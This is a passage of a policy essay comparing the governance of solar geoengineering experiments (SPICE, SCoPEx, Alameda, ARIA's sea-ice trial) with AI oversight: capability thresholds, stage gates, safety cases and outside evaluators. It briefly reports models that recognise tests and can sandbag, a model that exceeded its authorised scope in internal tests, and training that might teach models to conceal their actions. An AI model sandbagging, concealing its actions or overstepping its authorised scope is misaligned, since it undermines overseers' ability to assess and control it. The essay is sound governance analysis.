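Companies have already written such thresholds into their safety frameworks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework has two levels for cyberattacks, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal.

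OpenAI first treated a model as High at launch in February 2026, as a precaution, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that on 7 August the company announced it could not rule out that its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, had reached Critical, and that it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stronger controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level. The company was willing to announce an awkward result about its own product, which counts in favour of capability thresholds. But it reached that result when the model existed and its staff were already working with it.

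Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, concerns significant help with known kinds of weapon, and CB-2 concerns novel ones that could do far more damage. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet judged that it had not reached CB-2. These statements are compatible because a model might speed up an expert team's work without enabling a new type of weapon. But another assessor could disagree, on the same evidence, about what counts as significant help or a novel weapon. Assessors would have much less room to disagree about the amount of sulphur dioxide in a canister, because they could weigh it.

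In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework, described by Zhang and colleagues, with two kinds of line. A yellow line is an early warning that more protection and oversight are needed, and a red line marks an unacceptable risk that may stop further development or release. The yellow line gives a developer a margin for error, much as Parson and Keith's lower limit does. One of the red lines for biology is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". The tests for it include WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. A model could answer every question correctly and still be of little use to someone who had never worked in a laboratory, so the score is only indirect evidence of whether the model has crossed the red line.

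Uplift studies come closer to measuring what the threshold describes, but they take much longer, because volunteers need time to learn and make mistakes. A developer that releases a new model every few months may replace the model being studied before the results are ready.

### When the tests run out

If a model completes every task in a test, the result can show that the model is above any threshold the tasks cover, but not how far above, or whether it has also reached a higher threshold. METR measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that point. Evaluators can write harder tasks, but a task that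 takes an expert several weeks is expensive to design and check.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models a mix of test transcripts and records of ordinary use and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Newer models may well do better.

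A model's ability to recognise a test is a problem only if the model then behaves differently. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) showed that models can be prompted to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge while still doing well on general ones. This is good evidence that a low score can understate what a model can do, but it does not show how often a model would hold back unprompted. Stratospheric particles do not pose this problem, because they reflect the same amount of light whether or not anyone is measuring it.

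A test result applies only to the model as tested. Better tools, further training or more working time on each problem can later take the model over a capability threshold. A compute threshold would also miss the effect of more working time, because the extra time adds nothing to the training computation.

### Does the amount bound the effect?

A team with one tonne of sulphur on board knows before launch the most it can release, and even under generous assumptions the global forcing would be around 10⁻⁶ W/m² or less. The exact figure doesn't matter much, because even if the true forcing were ten times the estimate, the experiment would have no measurable effect on the climate. An AI developer knows about equally well in advance how much computation a training run will use, but cannot use that figure to list what the model will be able to do.

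The contrast between mass and computation is only partial. As Hamilton argued, the mass of a release does not limit its political effect. It is also a poor predictor of the physical effect of cloud brightening, where Keith and colleagues expected that uncertainty about how whole cloud systems respond might exceed uncertainty about the droplets. Computation does loosely limit a model's capability over short periods. Nobody in 2026 expects a language model trained from scratch with 10²⁰ FLOP to break into a bank's computer systems. A regulator can therefore exempt very small training runs with some confidence, as Parson and Keith wanted to do for very small releases.

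The difference matters most near the frontier. Scientists who doubled the largest previous release of sulphur could expect roughly double the forcing or somewhat less. When a company doubles its largest training run, the model may improve only slightly at most tasks but suddenly become able to complete a type of cyberattack at which every earlier model failed. A compute threshold is therefore better for deciding which developers must test their models than for deciding which models are dangerous. Because tests can also miss dangerous capabilities, developers need to strengthen protection whenever they cannot rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold, as OpenAI did in August.

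Even this modest use of computation may not last. Parson and Keith's two limits are still a factor of 10,000 apart, as they were in 2013. In AI, the same factor separates 10²⁵ FLOP from 10²¹, which is roughly a month's work for a single high-end chip. If the computation needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, an ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would need only that one chip in a little over eight years, or in about five if it fell sixfold a year. The trend may well slow before then. If it does not, a threshold low enough to catch that ability would cover anyone who owned such a chip.

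## Approval in stages

Thresholds sort projects by size or danger, but a single project can start small and become dangerous later. Staged approval divides the project into phases and puts a decision, called a stage gate, before each one. Companies developed the method for new products. They spend a little, review the results, and decide whether to spend more, usually based on technical feasibility, likely sales and risk. In 2010 British research funders adopted it for a geoengineering test that would release only water.

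### The SPICE balloon

Owen (2014), who helped design the review, describes the case in *Solar Radiation Management and the Governance of Hubris*. In March 2010, several UK research councils, led by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), brought scientists together for a couple of days to devise geoengineering projects, with mentors and with reviewers who judged the ideas as they developed. One result was SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering), a project to study which particles might cool the planet, how to get them into the stratosphere, and what the effects might be.

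About £500,000 of the £1.6 million grant was for an outdoor test. A helium balloon would hold up a one-kilometre hose, and engineers would pump water through the hose to see how it and the balloon behaved in different weather. They wanted to use the results to design a system 20 kilometres high. The test would release about a bathtub of water over an airfield in an unpopulated area. The universities' ethics committees approved it with little or no comment.

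The funders expected controversy anyway, so they made the money for the test conditional on an independent review. In late 2010 they met the SPICE team and a group of social scientists to choose the criteria, but the meeting could not agree. Owen then worked with EPSRC to draw up five:

1. The test is safe, and the team has identified and managed the main risks.
2. The test complies with the relevant regulations.
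3. The team can explain the project's nature and purpose clearly to outsiders, and has taken advice on how to do so.
4. The team has described possible future uses and their effects, and has arranged to review them as new information emerges.
5. The team has found ways to learn what the public and interested groups think of those uses.

The panel met in June 2011. Its members were two social scientists, an atmospheric scientist, an engineer who knew high-altitude balloons, and an adviser to an environmental group. On each criterion they could recommend a pass, a pass once the team had supplied more information, or a fail. The research councils would make the final decision. The panel was satisfied on safety and regulation but wanted more work on communication, future uses and public opinion.

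On 26 September, the councils postponed the test, which was due to launch in October. The same day, they received a letter from more than 50 organisations arguing that the test would distract from cutting emissions and demanding that they cancel it.

While the team worked on the remaining criteria, its leader learned of a patent application for a system to deliver particles through a hose and balloon. A mentor at the 2010 funding event had filed it just before the event and named two SPICE scientists as inventors. EPSRC later found no evidence that anyone had broken its conflict-of-interest rules. In May 2012 the team cancelled the test, citing the patent and the lack of rules for geoengineering, and the councils accepted the decision.

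The funders delayed the balloon test on the panel's advice, and the scientists cancelled it themselves; the panel never rejected it. The delay was useful because the patent came to light during it, but none of the five criteria mentioned patents or financial interests. That is surprising, since such interests would affect how people judged the project's purpose.

Most objections were about that purpose. *Public Engagement with Biotechnologies Offers Lessons for the Governance of Geoengineering Research* (Stilgoe, Watson and Kuo, 2013) reports on 29 interviews with campaigners, scientists and others, and a workshop with 15 participants. Those consulted broadly agreed that the test posed no direct environmental risk, but that it was contentious and needed more discussion. One person said, "The purpose was the problem." The interviewees were not a representative sample, because Stilgoe and colleagues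 had looked for critical but constructive opinions. According to Owen, almost everyone in separate focus groups was willing to let the test go ahead, though very few were comfortable with eventual deployment.

The panel could do little about an objection to the purpose, because the councils had told its members at the start that they could not discuss whether SPICE should have received funding. Owen thinks the process would have been better and more legitimate if the funders had used the same kind of criteria when they first chose projects. He is probably right, because by June 2011 the panel could improve or delay the test but could not consider whether Britain should be developing this kind of equipment.

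Another drawback of judging experiments by their purpose, as Parson and Keith pointed out, is that scientists may disguise it. Stilgoe and colleagues mention E-PEACE, an outdoor experiment on cloud formation that took place at about the same time as SPICE. It was clearly relevant to geoengineering, but its scientists did not call it geoengineering, and it escaped some of the attention that SPICE received.

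### ARIA's longer process

ARIA, the British agency that funds high-risk research, now runs a more elaborate version of the SPICE review. ARIA's *Exploring Climate Cooling* describes a £56.8 million programme with 22 research teams, five of which plan outdoor experiments. ARIA considers an outdoor experiment only if modelling and indoor work cannot answer an important question. The experiment's effects must disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible, and the team may not release anything toxic.

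A team first works out its technical needs and looks for possible sites. It then holds events where local people can help design the experiment, and an independent assessor examines the environmental and legal issues and publishes the findings. If local support is too weak, ARIA puts the experiment on hold. Next, ARIA's staff and an oversight committee of outside experts review the plan. During the experiment, the team monitors the environment and must stop if it sees unexpected effects.

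The committee can recommend approval, changes or refusal. According to ARIA's *Programme oversight + governance*, the agency's chief executive, who is accountable to Parliament, makes the final decision. The committee for SCoPEx, Harvard's balloon experiment, was also only advisory. Before an experiment begins, ARIA publishes the committee's letter and the chief executive's reply, with an explanation of any disagreement. Committee members are free to criticise the decision publicly.

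ARIA has also addressed the problem that ended SPICE. Every team has signed a binding pledge to publish its data and to let anyone use its patents for research for free. A researcher could still patent an invention whose value depends on the results, but other scientists could at least test it.

By autumn 2026 only the sea ice project had carried out an outdoor experiment with ARIA's money.

| Experiment | What the team plans to do | Progress |
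|---|---|---|
| Arctic sea ice, Canada | Pump seawater onto winter ice, where it freezes and thickens the ice | Began in January 2026; first year of testing complete |
| Cloud brightening, Great Barrier Reef | Spray seawater and measure how much more light the clouds reflect | Building on sites and local relationships from earlier Australian tests |
| Charged fog, UK | Electrically charge a patch of fog about the size of a tennis court | Three possible sites; local talks and assessments under way; tests in winter 2027–28 if approved |
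| Cloud brightening, UK | Spray seawater in bursts of 5 to 10 minutes | In design; no outdoor test before 2028, and only with further funding |
| Mineral dusts, location undecided | Expose milligrams of dust to the stratosphere inside a container on a glider, releasing none | In design |

The sea ice project is the only one that shows how the gate works in practice. ARIA's Exploring Climate Cooling Oversight Committee (2025) recommended approval on 9 December, provided that ARIA confirmed the experiment was legal and the teams kept consulting local communities. But the committee noted that Real Ice, one of the organisations involved, aims to "prove and scale" ways of preserving Arctic ice. The experiment might therefore be the first step towards something much larger. The committee wanted ARIA to do its best to get consent from two bodies that represent Inuit nationally and internationally,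 and suggested that ARIA could consider postponing the experiment if they had not consented by the start date.

Nine days later Ilan Gur, the chief executive, approved the funding. In ARIA's *Re-thickening Arctic Sea Ice (RASi) outdoor experiment series* (2025), he wrote that the two communities where the work would take place had consented. He told his staff to try to consult the larger Inuit bodies before the experiment began, but it could start without their agreement, which he treated as something to build over time.

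Gur also made an independent legal assessment a condition of approval, although ARIA's published process puts that assessment before the committee's review. An unfavorable assessment would lead staff to review the experiments but would not necessarily stop them. The Arctic winter may have encouraged him to approve first and settle the details later, since a team that misses it must wait a year. Even so, anyone who reads the two letters can see which advice he took and which he softened, and very few decisions about risky research are as easy to check.

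### Exit ramps

A stage gate applies to one experiment or one phase. The National Academies committee that proposed an American research programme in 2021 also wanted "exit ramps", which are criteria set in advance for ending all or part of the programme. Reasons to stop would include evidence that the technology posed unacceptable physical, environmental, social or geopolitical risks, and clear signs that the research was seriously weakening efforts to cut emissions or adapt to climate change.

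The case for exit ramps is that people judge the reasons for stopping more fairly before they have jobs, budgets and reputations invested in continuing. Models and small experiments could produce a finding about physical risk. Showing that research was weakening climate policy would be much harder, because nobody can observe the same country over the same years without the research. The United States never set up the programme, so nobody has tried to use its exit ramps.

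An AI company could, for example, promise to abandon a training method if models trained that way repeatedly concealed what they were doing and its engineers could not correct the problem. A stage gate would stop only the model that failed, and the company could use the same method on the next one. The promise would be hard to keep if the method was responsible for most of the company's progress.

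### Four possible gates for an AI model

In the earlier example, a company's engineers expect their next model to be unusually good at finding software flaws. The company could be required to get separate approval before training the model, doing further reinforcement learning, deploying it internally and releasing it.

Before training, reviewers can examine only the plan, the amount of computation, the protection against theft, and the previous model's test results. This stage is best for checking that the company has prepared for a bad surprise. Refusing approval at this point also prevents the most harm, because the new model doesn't yet exist and can't be stolen or misused.

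The company can test the model after pretraining, before reinforcement learning begins. It can also pause training at any point without losing work by saving a copy of the parameters, called a checkpoint, and resuming from it later. But reinforcement learning has no natural end, so the company would need to schedule reviews in advance, perhaps after a set amount of computation or a set improvement on a test. Otherwise it might pass one review and then train for months without another.

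Internal deployment is the easiest step to overlook. The model may get access to the company's code, its computers and the training of its successor, so a mistake or an attack could do serious harm before outsiders knew the model existed. The company would need to hold this review before staff began to use the model widely, because they would soon depend on it.

Reviewers have the most evidence just before release, but by then the company has paid to develop the model and its customers may be waiting. If the company offers the model online, it can start with a few users and add more later, but if it publishes the parameters, this is the last stage at which reviewers can withhold approval.

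### What a safety case adds

At any of these gates, reviewers could require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated next step. Britain introduced safety cases for offshore oil and gas after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988. Operators had to write one for each installation, and the regulator had to accept it before the installation could operate.

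For the flaw-finding model, the main claim might be that another month of reinforcement learning inside a particular data centre will not cause serious harm. The company would divide this into smaller claims that the model cannot reach outside computers, that staff will notice in time to stop it if it tries, that thieves cannot copy the parameters, and that tests during the month will detect any dangerous new ability before it can cause serious harm. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as the results of a test in which hired experts attack the data centre's defences, and a reviewer can look for the weakest claim.

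*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments that a model is safe into four kinds. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the model will behave well even though it could cause harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers have judged it safe. The first argument is the simplest to make, but it stops working as models improve. Developers then have to rely on arguments that are harder to support with evidence.

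A safety case also reverses the burden of proof. The developer must give good reasons to think the work is safe before it can continue, whereas under an ordinary capability threshold, work continues unless a test finds danger, even if the test has missed something.

A badly written safety case can make matters worse by reassuring people. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that the people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. An AI company that writes a safety case for a training run it has already scheduled will likewise be tempted to assume the run is safe.

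### OpenAI's decisions in September 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI, which had paused some of its training over the summer, proposed that safety cases should come before frontier reinforcement learning runs are continued. This is a good point at which to require approval, because there is already a model to test and stopping does not destroy it. The proposal's effect depends on who has to accept the safety case. In the North Sea, a regulator had to accept safety cases. If OpenAI's own managers accept them, the proposal would improve the company's reasoning but would not give anyone else the power to refuse approval.

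That month OpenAI also released in stages GPT-6 Astra, the model it had placed at its Critical level for cyberattacks. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes a release to selected organisations from 3 September and to paying ChatGPT users and business customers over the following days. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. OpenAI plans to widen access and relax some of these restrictions through a programme called Daybreak.

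This resembles the sea ice experiment, which starts with 0.1 square kilometres and may grow to between 0.5 and 1 if the communities are supportive. But the experiment's early stage is safer because it is physically small, whereas the restricted version of Astra is already a very capable model, with limits on who may use it and what it will answer. If someone got around the limits or stole the parameters, restricting access would offer no protection. Staged access is still much better than giving everyone the full abilities at once, because OpenAI can watch how the first users behave and withdraw access.

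OpenAI went further with the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the company shelved a public release planned for October after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Unlike Anthropic in 2025, OpenAI gave up a launch, at least temporarily, though no law required it to.

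There are two reasons not to make too much of this. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on sale, so it lost an improvement rather than its only product. A model that exceeds its instructions might also annoy customers and expose the company to lawsuits, so caution is partly a commercial decision. Caution would be harder with a model that did exactly what paying customers wanted but put other people at risk.

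### A funder's gate and a developer's gate

In Britain, people outside the research team had the final say on the criteria. The SPICE scientists took part in the discussion, but Owen and EPSRC drew up the list. ARIA likewise sets the rules for the teams it funds. OpenAI, by contrast, defines its own capability levels, chooses the tests and can revise both. Its engineers probably understand the risks better than any outsider, which is a good reason to involve them in writing the criteria, but not to let the company approve its own work.

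The two fields differ even more in who can stop the work. The SPICE balloon could not fly without the councils' money, and an ARIA team also needs a site, permits and enough local support. OpenAI needs no grant, and no American law requires a regulator's approval before a training run or a release, though the company's managers can stop a run in minutes, faster than any funder could.

The SPICE panel knew how the test's bathtub of water would affect the environment, but it struggled with the test's purpose, which no measurement could settle. Reviewers of AI research face almost the opposite problem. A company's immediate purpose is usually plain, since it wants to build and sell a better model, but reviewers cannot be sure what the model will do. A similar panel for AI would therefore need different members, including people who can run their own tests during training, because reading the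 company's documents would not be enough.

Delay did little direct harm to the SPICE project. The hose and balloon would have behaved the same way a year later, and the team had no commercial rival. The indirect harm may have been greater. Currie argues in *Geoengineering Tensions* that when a respected and well-funded project cancels a harmless test, other scientists and funders conclude that the field is a "bad bet". Young researchers have particular reason to avoid it, because hiring committees often give less weight to interdisciplinary publications. Nobody knows how many people the cancellation put off. Public money returned with ARIA, but ARIA's first outdoor experiment began more than fourteen years after the SPICE balloon was due to fly.

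Delay immediately costs an AI company money. If a new model leads its competitors for only a few months, a two-month review could eliminate much of its earnings. Delay can also harm the public, because people who defend computer networks would wait longer for a model that finds flaws. But the company and its investors would bear the full financial loss from a delay and only a little of the harm from a disaster, so the company has a reason to approve doubtful cases, which a funder does not.

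A funder's gate is not fully independent either. The research councils had already chosen SPICE and did not want to reconsider. POST notes that ARIA has planned its outdoor experiments under "its own internal governance arrangements", and ARIA's leaders presumably want their programme to succeed. But a funder that refuses one experiment can spend the money on another, whereas a developer that refuses to approve its own model has no similar way to recover what it loses.

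A stage gate run by the developer differs from one run by an outside funder, even when the stages and criteria look the same. Companies first used stage gates to judge whether a product would work and sell, and the gates worked because a company that was too lenient lost its own money. The British funders used the same method to protect the public, and they did not let the scientists decide whether to fund the test. An AI company that runs its own gate has to protect the public from a product it wants to sell.

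A company could narrow this difference without giving up the final decision. ARIA's chief executive also has the last word, but he must publish the committee's advice and his reply before the experiment starts. An AI company could do the same before each release, leaving out details that would help an attacker. People could then see when the company had overruled its reviewers and why, instead of learning of the decision from a newspaper, as they did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

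## Outside overseers and the power to refuse

When a company publishes its reviewers' advice, people can see its decision but can't change it. In solar geoengineering, outsiders have stopped two American projects: Harvard's balloon experiment, SCoPEx, and the University of Washington's salt spray in Alameda. Only Harvard had appointed an expert committee to oversee its work, but in both cases the refusal came from whoever controlled the site.

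### Harvard's committee

Harvard researchers proposed SCoPEx, the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, in 2014. Frank Keutsch, a chemist, led it with David Keith. They wanted to see how a few kilograms of particles would behave in the stratosphere and use the measurements to improve climate models. They openly called it a solar geoengineering experiment, which Talati says no researchers had done before. Because of that label, Harvard set up an independent advisory committee in 2019, which included Talati.

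No one had overseen an outdoor experiment of this kind before. Louise Bedsworth, who chaired the committee for a time, recalls in Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* that it began with "a blank piece of paper". Its framework had four parts. A financial review checked for conflicts of interest, which the criteria for the SPICE balloon had left out. A technical review assessed whether the experiment was safe and scientifically worthwhile, and a legal review assessed whether it complied with the law. The last part, societal engagement, set out how the team should consult the public. The committee made recommendations, but Harvard kept the power to decide.

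Harvard created the committee after the team had already worked on SCoPEx for several years. The committee therefore could not influence the project's early choices, and critics accused Harvard of creating it just to justify the project. Harvard had also intended the committee for an experiment in the United States, according to Talati (2024) in *Brief Reflections on the SCoPEx Advisory Committee and Implications for Research Governance*, but the team then arranged a test flight in Sweden.

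### The flight that released nothing

The flight was due to launch in June 2021 from Esrange, a space centre near Kiruna in northern Sweden. The Swedish Space Corporation, the state-owned company that runs Esrange, said in *Comment on a planned technical balloon test flight for the Harvard University* (2021) that the flight would test steering, power, navigation and communications, and would release no material.

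Kiruna lies in the homeland of the Saami, the Indigenous people of northern Norway, Sweden and Finland and of Russia's Kola Peninsula. Nobody from Harvard had consulted them. According to *Dimming the midnight sun?* (2023), the Saami Council, which represents Saami organisations in all four countries, learned of Harvard's plan in February 2021 from an Indigenous group that campaigns against geoengineering. The Council had not taken part in debates about geoengineering before then.

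On 24 February the Saami Council and three Swedish environmental groups wrote to Harvard's committee. In their letter, *Regarding SCoPEx plans for test flights at the Swedish Space Corporation* (2021), they objected partly to procedure. As far as they knew, the team had agreed on a flight without talking to the Swedish government, Swedish researchers or the Saami. Harvard had chosen the committee's members, and none were from Sweden. The groups also refused to judge the flight on its own, because it was meant to make a later release of particles possible.

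Their other objections were to the technology. The committee had drafted a plan for public engagement, and the research team had complained that no single project should have to settle whether geoengineering would weaken climate policy, or who should decide on its use. The team pointed out that projects in other fields don't have to settle such questions. The signatories answered that the risks of aerosol injection set it apart from other fields, and that more representative bodies had to consider these questions before anyone experimented. They wanted no further development without "full, global consensus".

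The team was right that a balloon project cannot answer such questions, but the signatories wanted the project to wait until other people had answered them. That might have meant waiting for ever.

At the end of March the Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight, in agreement with Harvard. Talati attributes the decision to Saami opposition and to the committee's own recommendations. According to Geoengineering Monitor, the committee then announced "listening-based engagement activities" in Sweden, but Bedsworth writes that the societal engagement never took place. Meanwhile, the Saami Council won the support of more than 30 Indigenous organisations for a letter asking Harvard to end the project.

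SCoPEx never released any particles. Keith left for the University of Chicago in 2023, and late that year the team told the committee it intended to suspend the project. Harvard announced the cancellation on 18 March 2024. The same day, the SCoPEx Advisory Committee (2024) published its final report and advised Harvard to restore some form of governance, with clear decision points, if it ever returned to such experiments. In *Controversial Harvard Geoengineering Project Abandoned After Advisory Committee Report*, Frumkin and Peng quote Keith as saying the experiment "got blown out of proportion". He blamed critical press coverage and activist pressure, and noted that environmental scientists often release materials on purpose.

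### The committee's own lessons

Ten members of the committee published their conclusions in *Science* in August 2024. *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* (Jinnah, Talati and colleagues, 2024) argues for governance that is in place before an experiment and is standardised, centralised or both. UC Santa Cruz, where the committee's co-chair Sikina Jinnah is a professor, summarises the proposal as follows. A public body with the power to enforce its decisions would lead, advised by a board representing different interests. Universities, non-profit groups and funders would set and enforce research standards, and privately funded projects would face a rigorous scientific review. The United Nations Environment Assembly would be a suitable forum for international governance.

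A standing body would have solved several of the committee's problems. It could have questioned the choice of Kiruna before the team signed an agreement to fly there. Nobody could have accused Harvard of creating it to approve SCoPEx. Researchers would have known their duties in advance, whereas the SCoPEx team and committee struggled over which of them should lead public engagement. Bedsworth adds that a research team needs social scientists as well as engineers, or it cannot act on the advice it gets.

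The members were judging their own work, but their account is more believable because they mostly criticised it. Talati, the most positive of them, thinks later projects can build on the committee's guidance on conflicts of interest, safety and engagement, even though the team did not use all of it.

One weakness of the proposal is that a public body with the power to refuse one experiment can refuse them all, and it might do so in an American state whose legislators want to ban geoengineering. The members could not have learned this from experience, because their committee had no power to enforce anything. A standing body would also have failed to satisfy the Saami Council, which opposed the technology as well as the procedure, but it would at least have given the Council someone other than Harvard to complain to.

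### Twenty minutes of salt spray

In Alameda, a city on San Francisco Bay, the researchers did not create a committee. They set up a machine like a snow maker on the deck of the USS Hornet, a retired aircraft carrier that is now a museum, to spray a fine mist of seawater and track the salt particles. They planned to release less than 100 tons a year. The machine ran on six days between 26 March and 5 April 2024, for less than three minutes at a time, according to Alameda Post's *Council Votes Unanimously to End Climate Experiment*.

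City officials learned of the experiment from the news. The city owns the pier, and it explained in *City responds to questions* (City of Alameda, 2024) that it had ordered a halt because the spraying breached the museum's lease. It also hired consultants, who found that the spray posed "little to no risk" to residents or wildlife. City staff gave the council a list of conditions for resuming the work, such as air monitors, limited hours and written confirmation from regulators.

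The council unanimously refused. The City of Alameda's *City statement regarding small-scale atmospheric studies* (2024) gives as reasons the lack of notice, the researchers' failure to approach regional air and water agencies, a wish for more analysis of health effects, and the nearby presence of the public, especially children. Sarah Doherty, who led the research programme, told the council that her team had thought the work met regional permit rules and that the museum's arrangements with the city covered it. Councilmember Malia Vella objected that even holding the hearing rewarded the researchers for disclosing nothing.

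A year later, more than 400 documents from the university revealed the team's private discussions. Hiar (2025), in *Researchers quietly planned a major test to dim sunlight, records show*, found a 2023 research plan that described a later test over 3,900 square miles of ocean. That area is roughly 100 by 100 kilometres, the same as the largest stage in the framework that Doherty and others published in 2026. In a text message before a meeting with museum officials, a team member recommended getting help with an air quality review but added, "I'd avoid scaring them overly." A publicist told the team not to mention the Alameda study to a visiting radio reporter, but the broadcaster later said the researchers had discussed it with the reporter.

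Doherty replied in SRM360's *New Details Emerge on Cancelled Outdoor SRM Experiment in Alameda* (2025), denying that her team was working towards the larger test, which she called a theoretical description based on published papers. Scientists had described such tests openly for years. But the plan the team submitted to a funder made the larger test depend on success in Alameda, so residents could reasonably think they should have heard about it. Doherty admitted that the team "waited too long to share information" with the public.

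### Harmless science, or late engagement?

Defenders of the two experiments can say that a few objectors blocked harmless science. The Swedish flight would have released nothing, and the Alameda council overruled its own staff (Karlamangla and Flavelle, 2024, *California City Leaders End Cloud-Brightening Test, Overruling Staff*). Some of the opposition came from well outside the area. A national environmental law group spoke against the Alameda test, and international campaigners had alerted the Saami Council. Keith told a think tank in 2025 that nobody would research controversial topics if they all needed large-scale consensus first.

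Jinnah and the other committee members think that late engagement caused much of the damage. The Saami Council heard about the flight from campaigners, and Alameda's mayor read about the spraying in the *New York Times*. Other teams consulted earlier and fared better. Australian researchers tested cloud brightening near the Great Barrier Reef with the consent of the local Indigenous organisation, which sent an observer to take part. But people near the reef may also have agreed more readily because the project was meant to protect it, whereas the Saami stood to gain nothing comparable from a test of balloon equipment.

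Late consultation explains the refusal in Alameda better than the one in Sweden. Most of the council's stated reasons concerned notice and missing information, and the researchers could have dealt with both before they started. But the mayor also wanted to know "where it's leading to", and the researchers might have lost the vote anyway if they had answered honestly about larger tests. In Sweden, consultation in Kiruna could not have produced a global consensus. Talking to the Saami first might have kept the Saami Council out of the campaign against geoengineering, or it might only have brought an earlier refusal. Even an earlier refusal would have helped, because the team could have looked for another site before announcing a launch.

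Refusing a harmless step can also be sensible. *Dimming the midnight sun?* explains that Indigenous peoples have often found that "consultation" means being told what others have already decided. A project is much harder to stop once a company or government has spent money on it, so Indigenous peoples who are in doubt say no early. UC Davis School of Law's *Even Research Into Tinkering With the Sky to Fight Climate Change*, by a member of the National Academies committee, observes that opponents in Sweden seemed to worry more about where the research might lead than about any one flight.

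Researchers who do seek consent must work out whose consent counts. Before Russ George dumped iron sulphate into the Pacific in 2012, one of the two Haida band councils on the islands of Haida Gwaii had approved the project, but the other had not, and many Haida people felt that the approving council did not speak for them. ARIA had a similar difficulty with its sea ice experiment, because the nearby communities had agreed but the larger Inuit bodies had not yet.

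The refusals may have discouraged researchers from being open. Bedsworth quotes one of SCoPEx's lead investigators as saying that "if we do this again, we won't be open in the same way". That reaction is understandable, since the Harvard team drew attention by naming its purpose and inviting oversight, but it would be the wrong lesson to take from Alameda, where secrecy was the main complaint. Local people can only stop work they know about, so unless the law requires disclosure, their refusals fall hardest on researchers who are open, while a private company such as Stardust can work for years with little public attention.

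### Who can examine a frontier model?

Outside overseers of AI mostly resemble Harvard's committee, which knew a great deal about SCoPEx but could not stop it. These overseers can examine a model but cannot block it. Alameda's council had the power to stop the spraying, even though it knew little about clouds.

Evaluators are the most established kind of outside overseer. They include non-profit groups such as METR and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let an American government institute test major new models before release. Developers usually give evaluators a nearly finished model for a few weeks.

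Outside evaluators' access depends on the developer. A team that can only send a model questions learns less than one that can also read its reasoning, remove its safeguards or interview the engineers. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it could read the model's reasoning and received background information from the company. METR disclosed that, in return, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report before publication. METR takes no payment for such work, which helps its independence, but an evaluator that displeases a developer may not get access to its next model. These evaluators can warn the company, publish what their contracts allow or refuse to take part again, but they cannot stop a release.

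Embedded evaluators would work inside the company. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to accepting them as part of a wider call to slow AI development, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI (2026) in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*. Evaluators present throughout a training run could see early test results, internal deployment and disagreements among staff, which an outside evaluator given only the finished model could not. Embedding them would also address the SCoPEx committee's complaint about arriving late, if they start before the company has fixed its plans.

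It is harder to keep overseers independent when they share an office with the staff they assess. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed inspectors at power plants. It pays them itself and moves them after at most seven years so that they do not become too close to the plant's staff. The commission can also order a plant to shut down. An AI developer that invites evaluators voluntarily can withdraw the invitation, so their power to stop work depends on the developer's willingness to listen. If the developer also chooses the evaluators, critics will raise the same objection that the Saami Council raised about Harvard's committee.

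Auditors required by law are harder to dismiss. California has a law on AI auditors, and Illinois will require audits from 2028. An audit normally checks a company's conduct against a standard, such as its own safety framework, while an evaluation tests the model. An auditor therefore needs access to records and staff as well as the model, and a legal duty to provide it is much better than voluntary cooperation. But if the developer picks and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. American law has dealt with the same problem in financial auditing since 2002 by having a public board inspect the auditors of listed companies.

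No American regulator has to approve a training run, so an unfavourable audit would have to take effect through publicity, a later penalty or the company's own directors. That can still matter, since a board that ignores a written warning may have trouble defending itself in court. But the audit may come too late, because a company could train a model, use it internally and replace it between one audit and the next.

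The European Commission comes closest to having both the power to examine models and the power to refuse them. Under Articles 92 and 93 of the AI Act, it can appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model, demand technical access to the model, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It is a standing public body with enforcement powers, much like the one Jinnah and colleagues want for geoengineering, and no developer appoints it. But it can remove a model only from the European market, so a company in California could still have its own staff use the model to build the next one.

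### Could a town refuse a training run?

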